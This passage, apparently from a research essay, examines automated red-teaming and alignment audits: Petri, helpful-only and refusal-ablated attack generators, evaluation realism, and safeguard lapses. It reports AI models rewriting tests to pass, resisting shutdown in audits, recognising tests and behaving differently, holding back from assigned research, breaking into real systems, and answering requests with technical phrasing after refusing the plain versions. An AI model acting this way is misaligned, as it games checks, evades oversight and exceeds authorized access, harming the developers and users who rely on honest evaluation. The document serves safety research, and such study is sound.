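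Much of the gain in coverage came from naming the cell, meaning the harm and style, in the instructions for each example attack. When the team did this, GPT-2's coverage rose from 60%, 69% and 73% to 75%, 83% and 82%, before any reward training. The full method then filled nearly the whole grid. The example attacks had filled only 32% to 37% of it, so the attackers had moved well beyond what they had been shown.

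This is the best evidence that training can reach attacks a model didn't previously write. It covers only the kinds of attack that someone put on the grid, and GPT-2 may have written attacks for the initially empty cells rarely rather than never. GPT-2 also doesn't refuse, but a safety-trained attacker might refuse or soften its attacks in some cells.

The evidence for the other training remedies has the same gap. Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, Zhao and colleagues used nearly the same setup, and Beutel and colleagues chose a model without guardrails. Their results show that these remedies can limit the damage done by rewarding success, but not that they can restore an attack that safety training has made very unlikely.

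Human-written attacks reach such cases more dependably. *Rainbow Teaming* needed human examples to fill its archive at the start, which helps coverage, although Zhao and colleagues count it as a weakness. One convincing message from a person who has worked with cult members gives the system something to rewrite that its own generator might never have produced.

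## Safety-trained models as auditors

Automated audits also start from something a person wrote, usually a short description of a situation that might lead a model to misbehave. The auditor invents almost everything else, including the company, its files, the software tools and the user's messages. If the auditor avoids some material or produces little variety, this can affect every part of the test except the original description.

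Petri, which Weilnhammer and colleagues used for their mental-health tests, is the best-documented tool for such audits. Anthropic released it in October 2025, and anyone can run it with the auditor and target models they choose.

### How a Petri audit works

An audit begins with a seed instruction in ordinary English. In one seed from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), the target is a coding assistant working on software with a real bug. The user asks it to fix a failing test by changing only the code, but part of the test is impossible to pass. The auditor has to find out whether the target cheats by rewriting the test. If the target asks about the impossible part instead, the auditor tries other wordings.

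The auditor makes a plan and writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. It then sends messages as the user. When the target uses a tool, for example to open a file, the auditor makes up the result. It can rewind the conversation to try another approach, or insert replies in the target's name to see whether the target continues from them. A judge model then scores each transcript for deception, sycophancy and other faults, and researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

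The first release had 111 seeds, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. Some targets tried to expose a company for "wrongdoing" as harmless as putting sugar in candy, and Anthropic suspects these models were partly following a familiar story pattern. If so, how an auditor tells a story can affect the result. Anthropic also acknowledged that using current AI systems as auditors fundamentally limits what the tests can find.

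### What people write and what the auditor adds

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two safety-trained auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed once with each target, which gave 362 transcripts per target. Most of the variety comes from the people who wrote the seeds. An auditor that always invented the same software startup and the same engineer would still put the target in 181 different situations. But each auditor runs a seed only once per target, so if it runs one too cautiously, it tests that situation only weakly.

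Anthropic advises seed writers to spend most of their time brainstorming, drawing on real incidents and conversations with colleagues. They then draft seeds, drop the redundant ones, try the rest on a few models and revise them after reading the transcripts. Anthropic sometimes includes older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in these trials because they misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to check that a seed can work, but a writer who relied on it might drop a seed that would elicit misbehavior only from newer models.

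When a seed was vague, the auditor tended to fill in unrealistic details, so the writers also added background, including specific and varied names and places. This suggests that the auditor wasn't varying names enough on its own.

Other audits leave more of the test's design to the model. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic picked 40 areas of Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. An investigator model (the later cards' term for an auditor) invented a scenario for each area about 25 times. Anthropic reports that these conversations soon diverged, but doesn't say by how much.

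The model had even more freedom in a follow-up audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran about fifty rounds of twenty auditors each, and after each round a model read all the findings and chose twenty new directions. One finding was that the target reliably refused ordinary requests for help making illegal drugs but occasionally answered the same requests when they were phrased more technically. The follow-up did not broadly contradict the audit based on handwritten scenarios. That is only mildly reassuring about coverage, because the model was told to follow up on misconduct already found, which leads it further into known problems but not necessarily to new ones.

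### Making the tests harder to recognize

A target that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. Petri 2.0 defends against this with the rewritten seeds and a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and triggers a rewrite if the move looks implausible. Among Claude models, the rate at which targets said they were being tested fell by a median of 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both.

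These figures cover only recognition that the target stated explicitly. Anthropic had revised the seeds and classifier with this measure in mind. It says it does not yet have firm evidence about recognition that targets leave unstated.

The classifier is meant to remove artificial details, such as a user who behaves implausibly, but keep the unusual circumstances the test needs, such as the target having access to secrets. Anthropic admits that the boundary is often unclear and that the classifier sometimes intervenes too much or too little. When it intervenes too much, it could turn a strange but believable user into an ordinary one, which would also reduce coverage.

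Most targets misbehaved about as often after the changes as before, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read these transcripts and concluded that some targets had probably missed or ignored the opportunity for misconduct because it now came later and among more mundane material.

The chance of recorded misconduct is

*P*(notices the opportunity) × *P*(misbehaves, having noticed)

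Suppose a target that notices evidence of fraud leaks it to a newspaper 20% of the time. If the target notices the evidence in 90% of conversations, the measured leak rate is 18%. If the auditor puts the evidence in a longer set of emails and the target notices it in only 45% of conversations, the rate falls to 9%, although the target hasn't changed. The conversations in which it missed the evidence are counted as ones it handled well. To separate them, the judge could record whether the target opened or mentioned the evidence, and the developer could then report the leak rate among the conversations in which it did.

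### Realistic materials and unrealistic plots

Kissane and colleagues measured realism by showing a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which came from real use. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit transcript. If the judge can't tell them apart, the rate should be about 50%.

Ten audits were run on each of five coding seeds, and each audit was compared with 25 of the first author's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. When the auditor made up all the materials, the audits' realism win rate was 4.6%. When it could copy from a collection of real system prompts, tool descriptions and software projects, the rate rose to 32.8%, and the judge was much less likely to object that the audit looked "too clean". The target cheated about as often as before, so the poor realism doesn't seem to have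 hidden much cheating in this case. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge, and other models might react differently.

Real materials helped less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In an audit of whether a model would prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero. A more detailed seed raised it to 15.0%, and real materials then added only about four percentage points.

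Part of the problem was the judge, Sonnet 4.5. When Kissane and colleagues gave it pairs of real conversations, it tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests. A developer who used it to filter out unrealistic audits would therefore tend to discard harmful scenarios first, even if real people had behaved that way. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias.

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to improve the user's messages with base models that learned from real users' opening messages in WildChat. The base models' messages were much harder to tell from real ones than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, an assistant model. Haiku also differs from these base models in size, so safety training may not explain the gap.

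The team then let a Petri auditor, Sonnet 4.5, request messages from one of these base models, Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters), in audits for sycophancy. The win rate for the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, but whole transcripts became no more realistic. The judge cited unrealistic user behavior less often, down from 21% of cases to 7%, but it still flagged the story as too neat. Real users in a crisis seldom escalate in orderly steps. The judge rarely cited neatness when it mistook a real conversation for a test, so neatness seems to be a real difference between audits and actual conversations.

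Only Sonnet planned the conversation. It described each message for the base model to write, then chose among the drafts. A safety-trained auditor can therefore send messages that sound more human and still plan a conversation like an assistant. Letting the base model plan as well might help, but the experiment didn't include that.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, the study that left out 32 of Petri's scenarios, tested using more computing power for each of the auditor's moves. The auditor drafts a move, the target comments on its realism, and the auditor revises it. The target then picks the most convincing version. This roughly tripled the realism win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though the rate remained below 50%.

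Concerning behavior rose slightly in the two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. The researchers found that the revised audits were less overt and more gradual. They suspect that this made the Claude models easier to pressure, and that the scenarios given to GPT-5.5 had become less harmful. Making the scenarios less harmful would be a form of sanitization caused by the search for realism rather than by safety training.

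With similar computing power, longer audits with several attempts produced more concerning behavior than the revisions did, at least when the researchers took the worst attempt. But those audits were less realistic. A developer who thinks the target behaves the same whether or not it recognizes a test should probably run more attempts, while one who suspects it behaves differently when it recognizes a test needs the more realistic audits.

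Anthropic has since released Petri 3.0, with an add-on called Dish that runs the target inside the real software its users would have. The new version also separates the auditor from the target, so researchers can change either independently. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, has taken over the project, and its *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 seeds.

Claude Opus 4.8 could still easily tell Anthropic's fully simulated audits from 89 real internal sessions. It had more trouble with audits that continued a real session using real tools, though these consisted almost entirely of the original session. Anthropic thinks the model recognizes subtle habits of style and storytelling in model-written text, which persist despite extensive prompting. Anthropic calls the result concerning because it has put more work into making these audits realistic than most other alignment tests have received.

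### Which models investigate Claude

Anthropic's internal audit resembles Petri but has more scenarios and lets the investigator give the target real tools on isolated computers. Four system cards from 2026 name the models that conducted it.

| System card | Investigators | Scenarios | Investigations per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Helpful-only Opus 4.5 | about 770 | about 2,400 |
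| Claude Mythos Preview | Helpful-only Opus 4.6; Mythos Preview itself | about 1,150 | about 2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Helpful-only Opus 4.7; Mythos Preview | about 1,300 | about 2,600 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5; helpful-only Mythos 5 | about 2,100 | about 4,100 |

Researchers from several backgrounds spent many days thinking up the scenarios for Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes the later lists as largely handwritten, and the number of scenarios has nearly tripled. This is direct evidence that people still supply much of the variety.

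All four audits used at least one helpful-only investigator, so Anthropic's main audit doesn't depend entirely on models trained to refuse. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic expected the helpful-only Opus 4.7 to be especially good at drawing out misuse, because it would write harmful user messages and insert harmful replies as if the target had written them. Anthropic uses the term "helpful-only" loosely here, as it does elsewhere, since its Mythos Preview card also calls the helpful-only Opus 4.6 a "reduced-guardrail" variant.

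For comparisons with other companies' models, the cards instead report results from the public version of Petri, with ordinary released models as auditors. The auditor pairs were Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for Opus 4.8. If safety training narrows an auditor's range, it is more likely to affect the rankings of different companies' models than Anthropic's internal results.

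Mythos Preview was the first investigator in this series with its normal guardrails. Anthropic had previously used a reduced-guardrail version of an older model, partly so that no model would evaluate itself. Anthropic made an exception because Mythos Preview was far better at the job than earlier models, drawing out more surprising and concerning behavior in more realistic scenarios.

A released model with its safety training intact thus did better than older models with less safety training. Mythos Preview was also much more capable, so safety training may still impair an investigator. But the result shows that a developer can gain more from a more capable auditor than from one with less safety training.

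### Auditors from the same family as the target

Every investigator and target in the table is a Claude model. Models from one developer learn from overlapping data and from similar ideas about what a good assistant does. If those ideas leave something out, the investigator may never try it, the target may never have learned to handle it, and the judge may not mark it as a fault.

The constitution test for Opus 4.8 shows how this could happen. The scenarios covered only areas where the constitution gives specific guidance, a Claude model played the user, and Opus 4.7 graded the answers against passages from the same document. Anthropic warns that a model may score well simply because it reasons like its grader, though it doubts this explains much of Opus 4.8's high score. The test can show whether Claude follows its constitution, but it will tend to miss harms the constitution doesn't mention.

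Anthropic checked for one kind of family bias by comparing Mythos Preview's investigation and judgment of itself with those of another Claude model. Anthropic saw no sign that Mythos Preview favored itself. Mythos Preview did not look significantly worse than an older model under one investigator and significantly better under the other on any measure. This check is fairly easy to pass, because a bias could shift many scores without reversing a significant result. The comparison also can't reveal a blind spot shared by the whole Claude family, because both investigators were Claude models.

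Models that judge audits may also need monitoring. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, the first model to do so since Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 judged the audit of Mythos 5.1, so the leniency would matter mainly if Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 the next judge.

In an earlier exercise, Anthropic's audit system identified models deliberately trained to sabotage the company, which is also evidence that a Claude auditor can catch a Claude model that has gone badly wrong. The system needed a human reviewer because its scores alone didn't always separate dangerous models from erratic ones. Sabotage is also a fault that the company's researchers had thought of, so catching it is an easier test than catching a fault nobody has imagined.

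Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in the audit of Mythos 5.1. Most investigations are in English, few run for very long, and the investigator has to play any other AI agents itself, which may not be realistic. The list doesn't include the possibility that the investigator's own training limits what it tries. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the assessment, and the review objected to a different omission, the thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that some behaviors are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could measure them well.

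Using real sessions can also create a blind spot. Some scenarios continue sessions in which earlier Claude models acted recklessly. Anthropic points out that a new model that was equally reckless in different situations would look safer than it is.

### Whether different auditors find different failures

Anthropic reports that changing the investigator changed the precise findings about Mythos Preview but not the overall trends across models. The two investigators also generally agreed on Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the rankings of Claude models are stable, but two investigators can produce matching averages without finding the same failures.

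Suppose two investigators each run the same 1,000 scenarios, and each gets the target to misbehave in 30. Both report a rate of 3%. If they succeeded in the same 30 scenarios, the second investigator added nothing. If they had none in common, it doubled the number of known failures. When two investigators find *n*₁ and *n*₂ failures with *m* in common, a method from wildlife counting estimates the total as

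*n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

If two investigators have found 50 failures between them, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 90. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. Investigators from the same family that avoid the same subjects will overlap more on the subjects they do try than they would by chance, so the estimate will be too low.

Chance also complicates the comparison. An investigator that runs the same scenario twice will write two different conversations and may succeed in only one. Developers would need to compare the overlap between two investigators with the overlap between two runs by the same investigator. Anthropic ran each scenario for Opus 4.6 three times, which would give the overlap between runs. The best investigators to compare would be the released and helpful-only versions of Mythos 5, whose scores Anthropic mostly averages together.

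The available evidence suggests that an auditor's tools can affect what it finds as much as the choice of auditor model does. When Anthropic let its auditor give Opus 4.6 a computer desktop, it found misuse that was absent or much rarer in text conversations. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote instructions for a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet.

AuditBench gives the most direct evidence about variety. Anthropic gave an investigator 13 different sets of tools and measured how well it identified what was wrong with the target models. The most effective tools overall used a second model to write diverse prompts for the target. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings helped mainly with the easier targets. Some tools turned up accurate evidence but didn't improve the investigator's conclusions, because the investigator used them too little, couldn't pick out the useful results or drew the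 wrong inference.

This fits the evidence that a model working alone tends to repeat the same ideas. It also makes the result with realistic prompts less disappointing, since a prompt-writing tool may help an auditor discover faults even if it doesn't make the whole conversation more believable. But AuditBench's result is about the benefit of a second source of prompts, and doesn't show that the second model has to lack safety training.

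## Using generators without safety training

A safety-trained model can narrow a piece of work without anyone noticing at first. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, describes a case in which Anthropic had Claude search for new kinds of training data that make models misbehave. Claude would refine existing methods but not invent new ones, and Anthropic learned this only three days later, when someone read the notebook by hand. thezvi isn't sure Claude was wrong to hold back, since anyone could use such a discovery to corrupt a model. But a red-team generator that held back in the same way would keep producing known kinds of attacks. One remedy is to use a generator without safety training.

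### The available generators

Developers can use a helpful-only model, a base model, a refusal-ablated model or a model trained specifically to attack. Researchers rarely train an attacker from scratch and usually take an existing model, then train it on attacks or reward it for successful ones. Several entries in the table are inferences from the related tasks described in earlier sections.

| Generator | Willingness | Skill | Variety | Realism | Who can get it |
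|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | High, unless some safety training remains | Close to the released model's | Probably like other assistants' | Probably polite and wordy | Its developer, and testers the developer chooses |
| Base | Usually high | Weak at following a description | Widest | Best for wording | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
| Refusal-ablated | Higher than its parent's | Can rise or fall | Unmeasured | Probably like its parent's | Anyone, for models with public weights |
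| Trained attacker | High on familiar goals | High where training rewarded success | Often narrow | Low unless rewarded | Anyone who can afford the training |

A trained attacker tends to produce only the kinds of attacks found in its training examples. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker was trained only on single messages, and in longer conversations it sometimes drifted from its goal. Some of its training examples came from GPT-4o mini, which is safety-trained, so those attacks may already have been mild.

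The loss of variety from such training can be small. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the released Qwen3-8B wrote successful attacks that were only slightly more varied than those of the best of the trained attackers. The more successful trained attackers also tended to write more varied attacks.

A safety-trained model can also be realistic enough to use as a user simulator. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) chose Claude Sonnet 5, an ordinary released model, after five experts rated six candidate simulators in ten scenarios without knowing which model was which. The experts rated only how realistic the users seemed, and the benchmark's conversations last at most six turns, so this doesn't show that Sonnet 5 would play a wide range of users or keep up a deception for long.

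### Six models with and without their refusals

No published study appears to have given one model the same number of attempts with and without its safety training and counted the kinds of attack or user each version produced. The closest evidence is about attack success rather than coverage.

In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) weakened the refusals of six small models by two methods, labeled A and B in the table. Each version then attacked two targets, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, with up to 20 tries at each of 200 harmful goals. The success rate is the share of goals on which at least one try worked, averaged over the two targets. The refusal rate comes from a separate test of 323 harmful requests put directly to each model. All figures are percentages.

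| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, A | Refusals, B | Success, original | Success, A | Success, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99 | 25 | 39 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 25 | 10 | 61 | 61 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81 | 51 | 22 | 46 | 71 | 53 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81 | 35 | 71 | 71 | 48 | 83 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 45 | 22 | 26 | 64 | 35 | 70 |
| Qwen 14B, reasoning | 39 | 29 | 27 | 52 | 55 | 63 |
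| Average | 74 | 31 | 32 | 56 | 53 | 67 |

The two methods cut refusals by almost the same amount on average, but only method B made the models better attackers overall. It raised the success rate of all six models against both targets, while method A made two of the reasoning models much worse at attacking. A developer therefore can't judge an altered generator by its refusal rate.

Method A seems to have damaged the models in other ways. Their average score for following exact instructions fell from 66% to 36%, and the share of their dialogue summaries with factual errors rose by 41.2 percentage points. Method B left both nearly unchanged. A model simulating a user has to follow a description and keep track of what it has already said, so a model altered by method A would probably do this badly even if it never refused. But Qwen2.5 14B lost about half its score for following instructions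 under method A and still improved more as an attacker than any other model in the table.

Some of these models, like the Qwen models in the self-play experiment, attacked readily although they refused direct requests. The original Llama 3.1 8B refused 98% of direct requests but achieved 61% of its goals as an attacker. When method B cut its refusals to 10%, its success rate rose by only about four points. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B still refused 71% of direct requests under method B, yet its success rate rose by 12 points.

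The consistent gains under method B are decent evidence that some safety-trained generators attack less effectively than they could. They don't show that the altered models tried more kinds of attack, because Halloran supplied the goals and a model could have succeeded on all 200 with the same trick. Llama 3.1 8B also scored every answer, including those it gave as a target, so some of the successes may reflect quirks in its scoring.

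Further training on ordinary, harmless instructions cut attack success by an average of 37.5% in the models altered with method B. Halloran recommends this training as protection against misuse. The effect is a drawback for testers, because training an altered model to write like a real customer could remove much of its ability to attack.

Other teams have had mixed results. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested seven altered models in the same setup as their own trained attackers, and concluded that such models don't automatically attack well. *AutoRed* (2025), a method for generating harmful requests, compared three generators on a dataset of 50,000 items. Mistral 7B produced 4,512 requests that passed a quality check, Mistral Large produced 1,944, and Llama 3 8B produced none. *AutoRed* attributes Llama's failure to stronger safety training, which is likely, but the three models differ in many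 other ways. The totals also don't show how many kinds of request each model wrote.

Researchers have often avoided comparing generators with and without safety training. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), earlier studies mostly used attackers with little safety training, such as Vicuna 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, because safety-trained models tended to refuse. The paper's experiments removed refusals from every attacker so that differences in willingness wouldn't distort a comparison of ability. That made sense for measuring ability, but it can't show how much the refusals had limited the attackers.

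### Altered models that differ in more than refusals

In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) compared four released models with altered versions that other people had published. The models worked as agents on 30 small security tasks, such as finding a planted bug, showing that an attacker could reach it, or checking that a repair worked. Each version attempted every task five times with the same tools and limits.

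These agents did work closer to an auditor's, which also requires using tools and keeping track of evidence over many steps. They didn't write attacks on chatbots or play users. The evidence score in the table runs from 0 to 5 and reflects whether the agent read the right file and named the right details in its report.

| Model | Success, released | Success, altered | Evidence, released | Evidence, altered |
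|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 3.27 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 2.80 | 0.21 |

The altered Gemma models did better than the released ones, but the removal of safety training may not be the reason. Neither version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma refused anything. On ten of the tasks, David and Gervais told the released version in several ways that the work was authorized, and the model never succeeded. The altered Gemma models were also much better at ordinary coding, where there was nothing to refuse.

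The altered Llama, by contrast, failed mainly because it couldn't use the tools properly, which happened in 124 of its 150 runs, compared with 35 for the released version. An auditor with that fault would find very little, even if it never refused.

David and Gervais would have blamed safety training for the Gemma gap only if four conditions held. One was that the altered versions had no similar lead on ordinary coding. They call the altered versions "not clean causal counterfactuals", because whoever altered a model may have changed more than its refusals. A study of generators could apply the same check and have both versions of a model play cheerful customers as well as abusive husbands. If the altered version plays both more convincingly, something besides its refusals has changed.

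A base model isn't a clean control either, because some recent ones already refuse direct harmful requests. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that models pretrained with certain combinations of safety measures kept more of their refusal behavior when researchers tried to remove it.

### What can leak

An unrestricted generator can produce dangerous material even when the target responds safely. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that, during training, attacker models often answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt that would get the target to answer it. The researchers gave these outputs no reward. A generator that does this leaves the harmful answer in the test logs, so the developer has to protect the logs as well as the model.

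Realistic simulators carry a different risk. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) warns that a model trained to write exactly like a particular person could impersonate that person or help criminals commit fraud on a larger scale. Naous and colleagues publicly released UserLM-8b for research, although current detectors struggle to tell its writing from a person's. The model imitates users in general, so it is less suited to impersonation, but a fraudster could still use messages that don't sound machine-written.

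Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a long failure of safeguards at a company that had thought carefully about them. The details here come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

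The incident involved missing filters, not helpful-only models. The filters check a conversation from outside the model, so a safety-trained model can still refuse without them. A helpful-only model on the same platforms would have had neither filters nor safety training.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people sent during the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic teams using the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations covered information with both harmless and dangerous uses.

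This is reassuring, but misuse would have been hardest to spot in red teaming. The *Risk Report* says that someone planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the contractors' employers. That person's transcripts would have looked much like everyone else's. If four of the 378 had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have missed all four about 72% of the time. Anyone monitoring a helpful-only generator faces the same difficulty, because an attack written for a test looks the same as one written for use.

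In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of these models, Mythos Preview, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model itself. Lending a helpful-only model to outside testers would expose a developer to the same kind of unauthorized access, and that model would be less likely to refuse an intruder's requests.

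The danger grows if the generator can take actions as well as write text. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment had left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorized actions.

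Anthropic blames its operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. An auditor also has a narrow task, which is to make the target misbehave. An unrestricted auditor therefore needs stronger containment when it has real tools than when it makes up the tools' results.

### What testers have to read

A generator spares people from writing attacks, but someone still has to read a sample of its conversations and check them against the descriptions. A generator that refuses less will probably write more convincing abusers and extremists, which makes the conversations more distressing to read. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it works only with data platforms that follow its wellness standards for crowd workers, whose jobs include adversarial testing.

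Having another model read the conversations first would reduce people's exposure to harmful text. But it would bring back part of the original problem, because a safety-trained model might mark a patient, courteous manipulator as harmless. People should therefore also read some of the conversations the model passed.

### Who has access in late 2026

Developers' own teams have the best access to generators without safety training, and Anthropic already uses helpful-only models as investigators in its main audits. Outside testers need the developer's permission. In July 2026, Anthropic named the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and the nonprofit METR as its outside evaluators. The summer's incidents show that at least some outside testers receive models without the usual cyber safeguards.

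Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. These arrangements put evaluators closer to helpful-only models but don't by themselves give them the right to use one as a generator.

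Vetted programs offer less than a generator without safety training would. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for invited users and released Fable 5 with broader filters, so an invited tester gets fewer filters but the same training. If that training makes the model play a manipulator too mildly, Mythos 5 will have the same problem.

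Researchers without access to a company's helpful-only model mostly use open-weight models, including published base models and simulators such as UserLM-8b. They can alter or retrain these models, and other teams can repeat their work. A study that uses a company's helpful-only model is harder to repeat because the company may withdraw the model or deny other teams access.

### Combining generators

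A developer can use more than one generator in the same test. Suppose the test needs ten conversations in each of 100 cells, and the released model refuses nearly everything in 12 of them. The helpful-only version can write those 120 conversations. It can also write one extra conversation in each of the other 88 cells, to check whether the released model has softened its attacks there.

If the target fails in 44 of the released generator's 880 conversations (5%) and in 13 of the 88 extra ones (15%), chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and someone should then read the two sets side by side. The helpful-only model writes 208 conversations instead of 1,000, so there is a smaller amount of dangerous text to store and there are fewer unpleasant transcripts to read. The check works only if the helpful-only model doesn't soften the same attacks, so it could miss mildness caused by assistant training.

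To estimate how dangerous Opus 4.6 could be, Anthropic tested several helpful-only and several safety-trained versions from different points in training. Some did better on questions about weapons and others on hacking or working independently, and Anthropic used the highest score any version achieved. The equivalent for generators would be to keep every failure any version finds.

Kang and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of model more closely, with a base model writing the user's messages and an aligned model supervising it. They suggest that the supervisor can also filter out harmful content. Filtering makes sense for simulating an online community, but in a red-team test it would reimpose the limits that the base model was meant to avoid. The supervisor would be more useful there if it checked only whether the user was still pursuing the assigned aim.

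With any mix of generators, a developer can use a fixed grid of risks and strategies to count what each generator adds. *AutoRedClaw* used only DeepSeek-V4-pro as its generator, and its first 500 successful attacks left many pairs of risk and strategy empty. Its coverage kept growing as it generated more attacks, so some of the empty pairs may only have needed more attempts. Giving a less restricted model the same number of further attempts would show whether it filled them faster.

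Real incidents can supply ideas that no model in the pool would have produced. *SSP-Bench* (2026) gives its generator older red-team prompts and reports of AI incidents, and asks for new prompts about the same or related harms. It asks for prompts of one to three sentences, on the grounds that real users write concisely. But it forbids role play, hypothetical framing and social engineering, so the set has no users who lie about their reasons. A developer would need another source for prompts from such users, such as conversation logs or people who have worked with fraud victims.

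thezvi concludes from the *Risk Report* that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the rest of Anthropic's sources. This suggests that outside experts with their own methods can find attacks that the developer's combined efforts have missed. It doesn't show that people are better than generators at finding attacks, because the institute's testers may use models as well.
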